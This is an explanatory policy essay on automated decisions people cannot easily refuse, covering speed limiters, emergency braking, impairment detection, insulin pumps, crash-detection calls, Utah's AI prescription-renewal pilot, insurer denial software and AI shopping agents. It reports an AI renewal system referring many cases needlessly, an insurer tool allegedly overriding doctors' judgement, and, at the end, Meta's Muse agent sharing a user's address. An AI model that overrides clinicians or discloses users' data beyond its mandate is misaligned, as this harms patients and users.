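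The best argument for going further than warnings is that they work only if drivers cooperate, and some may not want to. In many EU countries, fewer than half of drivers obey the speed limit on city streets. A driver who speeds by choice can ignore a five-second sound, and the pedestrians put at risk cannot override that decision.

Supporters also point to fuel savings. Germany's environment agency estimates that a general motorway limit of 100 km/h would save around two billion litres a year, according to newmobility.news. That is mainly an argument for a lower limit, because a limiter can only enforce an existing limit, and long stretches of German motorway have none.

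Critics worry most about errors. Caradisiac's *L'Europe cherche à freiner automatiquement votre voiture* (2026) calls automatic slowing particularly dangerous, and InsideEVs describes a hypothetical car at motorway speed that suddenly registers a 30 mph zone. Thatcham's results make this scenario plausible. The risk of such errors is a strong objection to a limiter that drivers can't override, but a much weaker one to the speed control that manufacturers are already allowed to install.

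A promise that drivers could override the limiter "in an emergency" would not settle the most important question, who decides what counts as one. If drivers could decide for themselves by pressing the pedal firmly, the new limiter would be much like the speed control in today's regulation, except that manufacturers could no longer choose a beep instead. If the override ended after a few seconds, a driver taking someone to hospital would have to keep repeating it. If the car reported each override to the police, drivers would have to justify themselves afterwards, and the report could be used as evidence against the car's owner.

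The most defensible next step is probably to make manufacturers pass a test based on limit changes, then require speed control in every new car while keeping the present override. Motorways would be the easiest place to start because they have fewer junctions and clearer limits, although they have few pedestrians to protect.

Some cars may soon exceed the limit on their own. The regulation lets speed assistance switch itself off while an automated system controls the speed, and in a driverless car the manufacturer's software determines whether the car obeys the limit. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (September 2026), ETSC asked the Commission and national governments to reject two speed-related functions in Tesla's FSD (Supervised), a driver assistance system. One is a speed offset, a margin by which the car can exceed the limit. A driver who presses the pedal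 harder has at least decided to speed on that road at that moment, but an offset is a standing permission to speed, which neither Tesla nor the driver has the authority to give.

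## Actions a driver cannot refuse or has no time to approve

A European driver can override automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator harder. About 100 drivers in Virginia have limiters that let them exceed the speed limit by only 5 mph, because they drove recklessly enough to risk losing their licences. Emergency braking happens too quickly for a driver to approve it, and a system that checks whether a driver is drunk can't sensibly rely on the driver's own answer. Such actions need a justification other than the driver's approval.

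### Virginia's limiter for reckless drivers

On July 1, 2026, Virginia started the first statewide programme of court-ordered speed limiters in the United States. Reckless driving there includes going 20 mph over the limit or faster than 85 mph on any road (Boleman, 2026, *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers*). The Code of Virginia's *Suspension of license on conviction of certain reckless offenses; restricted licenses* lets a court order a limiter for 60 days to six months instead of suspending the driver's licence. If the driver went faster than 100 mph, the court must either order a limiter or suspend the licence. Courts can order limiters for street racers for six months to two years.

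Some drivers get a limiter without a court order. According to Virginia DMV's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program (ISAP)*, the department gives drivers with too many demerit points 30 days to choose between a 90-day licence suspension and nine months of driving with a limiter.

The device locates the car by GPS, looks up the speed limit and stops the car from accelerating past it. WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* describes a demonstration in which the driver floored the accelerator and the car stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 mph on another.

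But the speed limiter can't brake or switch off the engine, so the driver has to slow down when the limit falls. It also doesn't enforce the lower limits in school and construction zones, according to the *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program (ISAP) Client Portal* of the Virginia Alcohol Safety Action Program, which runs the scheme. A reckless driver can therefore still speed past a school, where the limiter might do the most good.

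### An override worth 220 feet

*States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the override lets the driver exceed the limit by 5 mph for 30 seconds, twice between starting the engine and turning it off. Each use gains the car 220 feet on traffic moving at the limit, which may help a driver merge onto a highway. The override is almost useless in an emergency. On a 55 mph road, the two uses together save about 5.5 seconds, so a driver with a bleeding passenger would do better to call an ambulance.

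The override also does little about map errors. Some devices have placed the car on the wrong road, and Hurd imagines one that registers a 35 mph boulevard when the car is on a 65 mph highway next to it. If the override adds 5 mph to the registered limit, the driver can reach only 40 mph in traffic moving at 65. The car wouldn't brake suddenly, but once it slowed down, it couldn't accelerate back to the speed of traffic.

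Fleets that use limiters have had similar trouble, mostly at on-ramps and work zones. *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that most fleets had errors corrected within 24 hours, and some within 15 minutes. Virginia could reasonably require corrections that quickly. Its statute, the Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty*, requires the devices to work "accurately and reliably" and their suppliers to run a 24-hour phone line, but sets no minimum accuracy.

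The statute doesn't mention an override either. The legislature approved limiters for reckless drivers but left the technical rules, including how much control those drivers keep, to VASAP. The agency was still planning its formal regulation in July 2026, according to the Virginia Register's *Notices of Intended Regulatory Action* (2026). Until that regulation takes effect, VASAP runs the scheme under its interim guidance, *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program* (2026).

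Map errors matter more here than in an ordinary car because VASAP treats exceeding the speed limit as a violation and courts can use the device's records as evidence. If the map is wrong, a car travelling legally at 65 mph might be recorded as doing 65 in a 35 zone. Participants are also responsible for everything the device records, even when someone else is driving. VASAP's portal explains how to claim for damage to the car but not how to dispute a speed record. The programme should have a procedure for these disputes as well.

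### Whether offenders choose the limiter

Virginia's reckless driving program had 145 referrals and 90 installed devices after three months (Harmon, 2026, *Virginia reckless driving program installs 90 devices in first 3 months*). Hurd reports that offenders who can choose between a limiter and a licence that only allows commuting tend to choose the limiter.

A convicted driver who accepts a limiter to avoid a licence suspension is consenting under pressure, since refusing means a penalty. However, the state could have suspended the licence without offering a limiter, so the offer gives the driver an extra option. The conviction seems to justify the restriction, and the choice only lets the driver pick the less disruptive one.

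That justification is weaker before a trial. Virginia lets defendants install the device early, and the court may take this into account. G. Manoli Loupassi, a defence attorney in Richmond, told Boleman that he would encourage many clients to do it. An innocent defendant might accept months of restriction in the hope of a lighter sentence.

The choice also depends on money. Participants pay VASAP $50 a month, plus up to $100 for installation and up to $130 a month for the lease, so nine months can cost $1,720. The state can waive these costs for indigent people. Someone who earns slightly too much for a waiver may have to accept the suspension because they can't afford the limiter.

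The conviction also doesn't justify limiting other people. The device goes on every car the offender owns, so a spouse who shares the car has to use it too. The statute requires only that devices "minimize inconvenience" to such drivers. If the offender regularly drives someone else's car, the owner has to agree to the installation, in person or on a notarized form.

The best argument for limiters is that suspensions work badly. The Illinois legislature, in the law discussed below, cites research that about 75% of drivers with suspended licences keep driving, so even an imperfect limiter could still do better. The legislature also credits limiters with a 64% reduction in speeding in New York City's municipal fleet, but an offender, unlike a city employee at work, can borrow a car without one. Carscoops' *Caught Doing 100 MPH In Virginia?* notes that Washington, D.C., which started its scheme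 in 2025, hasn't released any data on whether it works.

### How Illinois and Washington State differ

The governor of Illinois signed the state's programme into law on June 26, 2026, according to Ride Illinois' *HB 4948 Signed by Governor* (2026). The text is in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4948*. Washington State's version is its legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1596* (2025).

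| | Virginia | Illinois | Washington State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | July 2026 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| Main trigger | Conviction for reckless driving | Two convictions within 12 months for going at least 26 mph over the limit | Criminal conviction that involves excessive speeding |
| Who imposes it | Court, or DMV for demerit points | Secretary of State | Court, or licensing department after repeated violations |
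| Length | 60 days to six months for speeding | Six months the first time, then 12, then 24 | At least six months if a court finds excessive speeding |
| Override | 5 mph for 30 seconds, twice per drive | Left to later rules | Three times a month |

In Illinois, the Secretary of State suspends the licence for 12 months the first time, and the driver can shorten this by driving with a limiter for six months without a violation. After a second suspension, the driver gets the licence back only by completing a year with the limiter, so refusing it means giving up driving.

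Washington defines excessive speeding as at least 10 mph over a limit of 40 mph or lower, or at least 20 mph over a higher limit. Its override has no fixed time or speed limit, so a single use could gain a driver far more than 220 feet. But the bill makes the override subject to a traffic law about passing slow vehicles, and it's unclear whether a drive to the hospital would qualify. The bill also lets judges require a limiter as a condition of release before trial. No conviction justifies the restriction at that point, so the judge should have evidence that this defendant is dangerous on the road.

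The states also have different rules for drivers' data. Virginia's devices must be able to send their logs to VASAP within 24 hours. Illinois normally requires companies to delete driving records after 30 days and lets them keep location data only to check compliance. Washington bars companies from sharing most of the data without a court order. The Illinois rule is probably the best starting point, as long as drivers have time to dispute an entry before the company deletes it.

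### Braking before the driver can answer

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an obstacle and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. Asking the driver first would defeat its purpose. At 45 mph a car travels 66 feet per second, so it would travel 132 feet if the driver took two seconds to read and answer a question. Good brakes can stop the car from that speed in roughly 90 feet on a dry road.

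The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety in the United States, reports in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that almost all new American cars and light trucks already have automatic emergency braking. The evidence that it works is much better than the evidence for speed limiters. Research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that automatic braking cuts rear-end crashes by about half.

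Automatic braking also activates by mistake. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of braking for no reason, or about one complaint for every 6,000 cars. The real number of incidents is probably higher, because many drivers won't report one that did no harm. Late in 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars because a software update could make them brake unexpectedly.

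The expected-value rule justifies automatic braking even when a crash is unlikely. If preventing a crash does 20 times as much good as a needless stop does harm, the car should brake whenever the probability of a crash is above 1/21, or about 5%. A car that braked at that threshold would make 20 needless stops for every crash it prevented. Few drivers would accept this, and the stops would also put the drivers behind them at risk. Waiting longer before braking gives the system better information but leaves the car less room to stop.

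A driver can't veto needless braking before it starts, so regulators have to control the error rate. They can test cars before sale, investigate complaints afterwards and order recalls. This only works if they know how often cars brake by mistake.

In 2024, NHTSA issued a stricter standard that requires automatic emergency braking systems to activate at speeds of up to 90 mph and detect pedestrians in the dark. On November 24, 2026, the agency proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

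*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposed two-year delay to the automatic braking standard unnecessary and dangerous. The group also finds it odd that the government is speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking. In 2024, NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year, so the delay could mean about 720 more deaths, or fewer if carmakers improve their systems early.

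NHTSA's test results are about cars that failed to avoid a collision, not cars that braked for no reason, but fixing one problem can make the other worse. Stopping from 90 mph takes about four times the distance needed at 45 mph, so the system has to recognise an obstacle much further away, when it is probably less certain. NHTSA has asked for data on false braking and its dangers. If it delays the standard, it should use the time to set a maximum rate of false braking as well. Otherwise carmakers could pass the crash tests by making their cars brake too readily.

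### Checking every driver for impairment

Since 2012, Virginia has required breath-test ignition interlocks for all drunk-driving offenders with restricted licences. Section 24220 of the 2021 US infrastructure law would extend the idea to drivers who have committed no offence. It says that technology to prevent drunk and impaired driving "must be standard equipment in all new passenger motor vehicles".

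The law allows a system that can "passively monitor the performance of a driver of a motor vehicle" and "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation if an impairment is detected". It also allows a system that passively measures whether the driver's blood alcohol is over the legal limit, or one that does both. "Passively" means the driver doesn't have to do anything, such as blow into a tube, so the driver has no separate moment to agree to the test.

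The law describes equipment inside the car that reacts to the driver's condition, and it does not let any official switch off a car remotely. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* both reject the claim in social media posts that this is a government "kill switch" that could turn off any car at any time from 2027. Still, the people sharing these posts are right that a car could automatically prevent a person from driving, with no human review of the decision.

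The requirement also isn't in force yet. The law required NHTSA to issue a detailed standard by November 2024, but NHTSA missed that deadline. Carmakers get at least two years to comply once NHTSA issues the standard, so one issued at the end of 2026 wouldn't bind them before the end of 2028.

### False alarms in a million trips

CarPro's *NHTSA Section 24220*, a post on a car-buying site, objects that even a system that is right 99.99% of the time would fail hundreds of drivers every day. The number depends on how many trips people make. Suppose people make a million trips a day, 1,000 of them with an impaired driver, and the system stops 95% of the impaired drivers, or 950. The table shows what happens to the sober drivers.

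| Sober trips wrongly flagged | Sober drivers flagged per day | Share of alarms that are correct | Average time between false alarms for someone who drives twice a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% | 50 days |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49% | 1.4 years |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% | 14 years |

If a system is 99% accurate for sober drivers, more than nine in ten of its alarms would be wrong. At CarPro's error rate, however, the car stops 9.5 impaired drivers for every sober one. Stopping drivers at that rate is worthwhile if the harm of wrongly stopping a sober driver is less than 9.5 times the benefit of stopping an impaired one. Drunk driving kills more than 10,000 Americans a year, so the benefit could be large, although most impaired trips don't end in a crash.

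False alarms may not be spread evenly among drivers, so the averages may not apply to everyone. A system that watches steering or eye movements might repeatedly flag a driver with a tremor or an eye condition. That person could be stuck every week, while other drivers are stuck about once in 14 years. A standard should therefore limit errors for particular groups of drivers, and people whom the system keeps misreading should be able to get an exemption or a different test.

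### Stranded drivers and privacy

A false alarm is worst when the driver has no other way to leave, for example during a wildfire or after an assault. The law's phrase "prevent or limit" may allow the car to restrict its speed instead of refusing to move. This would let someone escape a fire, but it would also let a drunk driver onto the road, and a slow car can be dangerous on a highway. If the car detects impairment during a trip, slowing gradually with warning lights would be safer than stopping suddenly.

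A second test would probably help more. Suppose the car offers a breath test to anyone it flags, and the test wrongly fails 1% of sober drivers and misses 5% of drunk ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first system, and alcohol caused all the impairment, the number of stranded sober drivers falls from 100 to one, and the car still stops about 902 of the 950 impaired drivers. The driver can also contest the decision on the spot. A breath test can't detect drugs or exhaustion, though, so a car that looks for those needs another check.

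An unrestricted override, like the one in European speed assistance, would solve the stranding problem. But it would also let a drunk driver dismiss the warning, and drunk people are bad at judging whether they can drive. A single emergency override that the car records might be a reasonable compromise. Some drunk drivers would abuse it, but fewer than if they could use it every night.

Monitoring raises a privacy objection because the car has to watch everyone to find a few impaired drivers, and insurers, police or divorce lawyers might want the results. The car can stop without sending data to anyone, so it could analyse the driver's condition itself and delete the data at once, but this answers the objection only if the rules require it. Section 24220 doesn't require carmakers to transmit the data, but it doesn't forbid them to keep or sell it. Illinois puts stricter limits on the data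 of convicted speeders than this law puts on the data of ordinary drivers. NHTSA's standard or a further act of Congress should correct that before the monitoring starts.

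## Approving automatic decisions in health care

An automated insulin pump acts on someone who wanted it, unlike a car that checks every driver for impairment without their agreement. A regulator has also approved the pump, and a clinician has prescribed it. Other automatic decisions in health care have much weaker approval.

| Automatic action | Who approves it | Main limits | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
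| Pump adjusts insulin | Regulator, clinician and wearer | Glucose thresholds and dose caps | Wearer, at any time |
| Watch or phone calls for help | User, often by leaving a default on | Calls only after an unanswered alert | User, during the countdown |
| AI renews a prescription in Utah | State officials, with the patient's consent | Listed drugs that someone has already prescribed | Patient or pharmacist can ask for a doctor, and the state can end the pilot |
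| Insurer refuses to pay for care | Insurer, in some cases through a clinician | The policy and the law | Patient, usually only by appealing afterwards |

### How an insulin pump chooses a dose

Automated insulin delivery connects a glucose sensor under the skin to a pump, and software sets the dose. Control-IQ, a system from the American company Tandem, repeats the same cycle every five minutes:

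1. The sensor sends the pump a glucose reading.
2. The software predicts the wearer's glucose level 30 minutes ahead.
3. It reduces the steady background supply of insulin if the prediction is below 112.5 mg/dL, stops it below 70, and increases it above 160.
4. If the prediction is above 180, it can also give a correction dose, at most once an hour.

The correction is 60% of the dose that should bring the wearer's glucose down to 110. Suppose the software predicts 200, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 45 according to the wearer's settings. The full correction would be two units, so the pump gives 1.2, assuming that no earlier insulin is still working. Holding back the rest is sensible because nobody can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it. If the prediction was too high, the pump can cut the background supply, but the wearer may still have to eat sugar.

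Each meal dose needs the wearer's approval, because meal doses can be large and the pump can't detect what the wearer is about to eat. The wearer enters the carbohydrates, the pump suggests a dose, and the wearer confirms it. The wearer can also interrupt a correction dose, or turn off the automation and keep using the pump.

If glucose readings stop for 20 minutes, Control-IQ returns to the background insulin rates in the wearer's settings. Stopping all insulin would be more dangerous, because a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without it.

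A sensor that gives wrong readings is harder to deal with. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could report glucose levels that were too low. The warning covered about three million sensors in the United States, and Abbott had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected to the fault. Those figures include people who dose by hand. In an automated system, a falsely low reading makes the pump withhold insulin that the wearer needs. Wearers can override the pump, but that doesn't help much because the screen shows them the same wrong number. They have to suspect the reading is wrong and check it with a finger-prick test.

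The benefits of automated insulin delivery are well documented when the sensor works. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva et al., 2025) randomly assigned 319 people to use the automated system Control-IQ or keep taking insulin as usual. Both groups had glucose sensors. After 13 weeks, the share of time in the target glucose range had risen from 48% to 64% with automation, and from 51% to 52% without it. One person in the automated group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. The trial was too short to show whether automation prevents long-term complications.

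The pump is a good model for standing permission. The wearer can learn beforehand what it will do at each glucose level, and the wearer both takes the risk and gets the benefit. A clinician can review the records and change the settings.

### When nobody answers the alert

An Apple Watch that detects a hard fall taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and offers to call for help. If the wearer stays still for about a minute, the watch starts a 30-second countdown and then calls the emergency services. Recent iPhones also call the emergency services after a severe car crash, unless the user cancels within about 20 seconds.

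Silence after a detected fall is good evidence that something is wrong, whereas a phone customer's silence is only weak evidence that they agree to call blocking. Suppose 2% of detected falls leave the wearer unable to respond, and 5% of unhurt wearers miss the alert. Out of 1,000 alerts, 20 injured people and 49 unhurt ones don't answer. If the countdown ends without an answer, the probability of an emergency therefore rises from 2% to 29%. Calling for help is then worthwhile if reaching an injured person does at least two and a half times as much good as a false call does harm.

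False automatic calls are much more common among skiers, who fall often and may not feel a phone through thick clothing. The New York Times reported that the emergency centre in Summit County, Colorado, received 185 inadvertent automatic calls between January 13 and 22, 2023. A fire department in the mountains of Nagano, Japan, counted 134 false calls among 919 emergency calls that winter and blamed most of them on crash detection. Apple adjusted the detection in software updates.

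Evidence of rescues comes mostly from individual cases. In December 2022, a car fell about 300 feet into a canyon in California's Angeles National Forest, where there was no phone signal. An iPhone detected the crash and helped the two people inside reach rescuers by satellite. Such cases show that the function can save lives, but not how many false calls it makes for each rescue. Emergency centres could measure this by recording the outcome of every automatic call.

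Crash detection is on by default, and Apple turns on fall detection for users who give their age as 55 or over. These defaults are easy to defend from the user's side, since an unneeded call does the user little harm. Much of the burden falls on dispatchers and on people whose own calls have to wait, and neither group can turn the function off.

### Renewing prescriptions by AI in Utah

Doctronic, an American health company, has a chatbot that can renew a prescription without a doctor's appointment. Utah normally reserves this decision for licensed professionals, but its "regulatory sandbox" lets officials set aside particular rules for one company while they study its product. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the terms. The service opened to patients in January 2026.

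A patient proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a newer prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. If the answers conflict or the case is complicated, it has to pass the patient to a doctor.

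The list of about 190 drugs leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it also leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This last exclusion is not strict, since the list included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone, and the memo proposes requiring laboratory results for patients who take any of them.

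The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases:

- In phase 1, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- In phase 2, the AI sends renewals directly, and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards for the next 1,000 patients.
- In phase 3, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Originally, phase 1 would have ended after 250 patients. The office has since tightened this requirement. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 renewals of its own, plus the office's approval. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of allergy tablets would provide almost no evidence about blood thinners.

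Even so, 250 renewals is a small sample for finding rare harms. If one renewal in 84 caused serious harm, a sample of 250 would have about a 5% chance of including none. Phase 1 also can't show directly what happens without a doctor, because the doctor can stop a bad renewal before the patient takes the drug. Phase 2 is the stronger test, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample for that phase instead of the full review in the agreement. If the state accepted the smaller sample, it would lose most of the evidence it needs before phase 3.

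### What the first results show

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

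For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 720 renewals. The first doctor hesitated over 65 of them, and the second doctor agreed with the AI on about 43 of those. Neither doctor would approve the remaining 22 on the information available.

The review method behind the 97% figure favored the AI. A second doctor checked the cases where the first disagreed with the AI, so the second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. If someone had rechecked the 655 renewals that the first doctor accepted, they would probably have objected to a few. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews, though the state has started an independent evaluation.

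The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This suggests that many disagreements are ordinary differences of opinion. But two doctors who see the same incomplete history can agree and both be wrong. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, told the board that agreement rates alone don't establish safety. The college wants independent studies that also look for important problems the system missed.

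The AI seems to be cautious so far. Doctors considered 31% of its referrals to them unnecessary. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. But TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as saying that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Any tuning should restart at least part of the review, since the published results describe the more cautious version. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has warned about this kind of "scope creep", where a company changes a tool after its approval and nobody examines it as closely again.

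After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

### The case for and against fewer doctors

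The benefits could be substantial. The office's memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. That 30% includes people who can't afford the drug, and a faster renewal wouldn't help them.

Doctors object mainly that renewing a prescription is a medical decision. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that each refill requires a fresh assessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for years. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, gives the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient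 develops a stomach ulcer. Smith often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argues that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer about phase 1, but the board was also worried about the later phases.

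A better argument for the pilot is that ordinary renewals aren't very careful either. The office's memo describes clinicians who approve requests from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can also give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorization. The American College of Physicians compares the AI with a doctor who considers symptoms, test results and other illnesses, but some patients don't see such a doctor now. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

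The memo acknowledges that this comparison is weak. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient, whereas Doctronic works from a text conversation and a record of past prescriptions. It may not have the patient's full health record, which matters most for the chronic conditions it handles. The office considered requiring either access to the record or a free video appointment, but recommended only encouraging them, partly because a strict rule would exclude people without a regular doctor. The requirement seems better, at least for the riskier drugs, because people with no records to share could still have the free video appointment.

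In response to the objections, the office removed two drugs from the pilot: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, which treats headaches. For blood thinners, the office proposed in a memo that patients answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, with any worrying answer going to a doctor. A working group from the medical board now meets with the office.

### The doctor whose name is on the prescription

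Every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, even when the AI sends it directly. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the physician approves it personally or through a protocol physicians have set for the AI. The office presents this as a guarantee that someone is accountable.

The agreement weakens that guarantee. Utah's licensing division promises not to take certain disciplinary action against a doctor who has no direct contact with the patient just for being the named prescriber and relying on the AI. So in the later phases, the named prescriber may be someone who never saw the case and whose licence is largely safe if the AI was wrong.

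A doctor who helped write the protocol, tested it and can suspend it has given meaningful standing permission. That differs from approving a particular patient's renewal, and the prescription should make the difference clear to the pharmacist. The agreement does require the company to tell pharmacists that a renewal came from an AI. Patients can still sue. Doctronic used to claim in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and the office asked the company to remove the clause.

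Utah's authority to approve all of this is also unclear. A state can suspend its own rules but not federal ones, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that counts as a medical device. Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission, and the agency said it hadn't authorized any AI chatbots.

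Utah has nevertheless gone further with a pilot, begun by Nolla Health in September 2026, in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews the next 500 patients' prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them. A first prescription is harder than a renewal because it needs a diagnosis, but a mistake with an acne cream usually does less harm than one with a blood thinner. A regulator should probably pay more attention to the drug than to whether the prescription is new.

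### When software helps refuse care

Utah's pilot automates approvals and leaves doubtful cases to its doctors. Health insurers also use software in decisions to deny requests, and a mistaken denial can save the insurer money.

The best-known dispute is over nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It estimates how long a patient leaving hospital will need care, for example in a nursing home, by comparing the patient with past ones. In November 2023, the families of two deceased members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans sued the company. These plans are the privately run version of the federal insurance that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

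| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| naviHealth used nH Predict to estimate patients' need for care | Not in dispute |
| UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022 | Reported by a US Senate subcommittee in 2024 |
| UnitedHealth let the tool override doctors' judgement | Alleged, and UnitedHealth says the tool doesn't make coverage decisions |
| The tool is wrong 90% of the time | Alleged, from the share of appealed denials that patients won |

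The 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, so it can't be an error rate for all denials. According to the lawsuit, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate is probably lower than 90%. But with so few appeals, denials could still be wrong very often without anyone noticing.

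In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let the families continue with those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The contract matters because the plan's documents told members that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. The ruling didn't establish that the allegations were true.

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, began testing the WISeR model in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI and other tools to review requests for certain services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some nerve stimulators. If a company recommends refusing payment, a clinician has to make the decision. The companies receive a share of the money their reviews save, so the approver has a financial interest in refusing. Medicare says it will adjust the companies' payments for the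 quality of the decisions, so independent checks of those decisions are essential.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health plans from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issue may make those decisions, after considering the patient's own circumstances. The law lets software approve requests, which seems right, since an approved patient has nothing to contest. It has little effect on Medicare Advantage, where federal rules largely override state law.

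### Signing hundreds of denials

A clinician's signature protects patients only if the clinician considers the case. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said its system only sped up payment for common tests by matching them to approved diagnoses. The refused requests were mostly bills for tests that patients had already had, so the refusals cost them money but did not keep them from getting treatment.

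Nobody can assess a patient in 1.2 seconds. At that speed, the clinician is at most approving the rule that produced the list, and the insurer should say so. A doctor who signs 500 denials in an eight-hour day has 58 seconds for each, which might be enough to confirm that a form is missing but not to judge whether a frail patient can safely go home. At five minutes each, the doctor could review 96 denials a day.

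SB 1120 specifies who must decide but sets no minimum review time, so an insurer could technically comply by having a clinician sign decisions within seconds. A fixed minimum would be crude, because cases differ and a clinician can leave a file open without reading it. The rate at which clinicians reject the software's recommendations is more informative, but a low rate could mean either that clinicians aren't checking or that the software is good. A regulator could find out which by adding requests that clearly deserve approval to the queue, marked for denial, and counting how many of those denials clinicians sign.

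## Approving orders, payments and account suspensions in food and shopping services

A clinician may sign an insurer's refusal quickly, but still has to sign it. When an AI agent orders groceries, it may pay with a login the user gave it earlier, without anyone approving the payment at the time. The sums are usually small, but an order can also reveal where someone lives and when they are at home.

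### Five decisions in one grocery order

People hardly notice the separate decisions they make when buying food. An agent buying food makes at least five, and its designer can have it ask the user before any of them.

| Step | What the agent decides | When it can ask | Risk if it doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the request | Whether to find or buy, and what "cheap" means | Before it starts | It buys when the user wanted a price |
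| Choosing a shop | Who gets the order and the user's details | Before it first uses a shop | A higher price, or a new company with the user's address |
| Filling the basket | Brands, quantities and substitutes | When the basket is complete | Food the user can't eat |
| Paying | The card, the tip and optional fees | When the final total is known | Money spent without permission |
| Arranging delivery | The address, the time and messages to the courier | At checkout, and again if the plan changes | Food left outside, or a stranger at the door |

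An agent that asked the user at all five steps would probably be slower than shopping by hand. One question at checkout can cover the last three steps if it shows the items, the full price and the delivery details together. A list of shops the user already trusts can replace the question about where to buy.

A shop may replace out-of-stock items after the customer has approved the order at checkout. Someone with a nut allergy may want to refuse all substitutes, so the agent should check whether the customer accepts them before it pays.

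A user's permission isn't always enough for an agent to place an order, because the shop can also refuse to deal with the agent. Amazon has blocked Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, from shopping on its site, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*.
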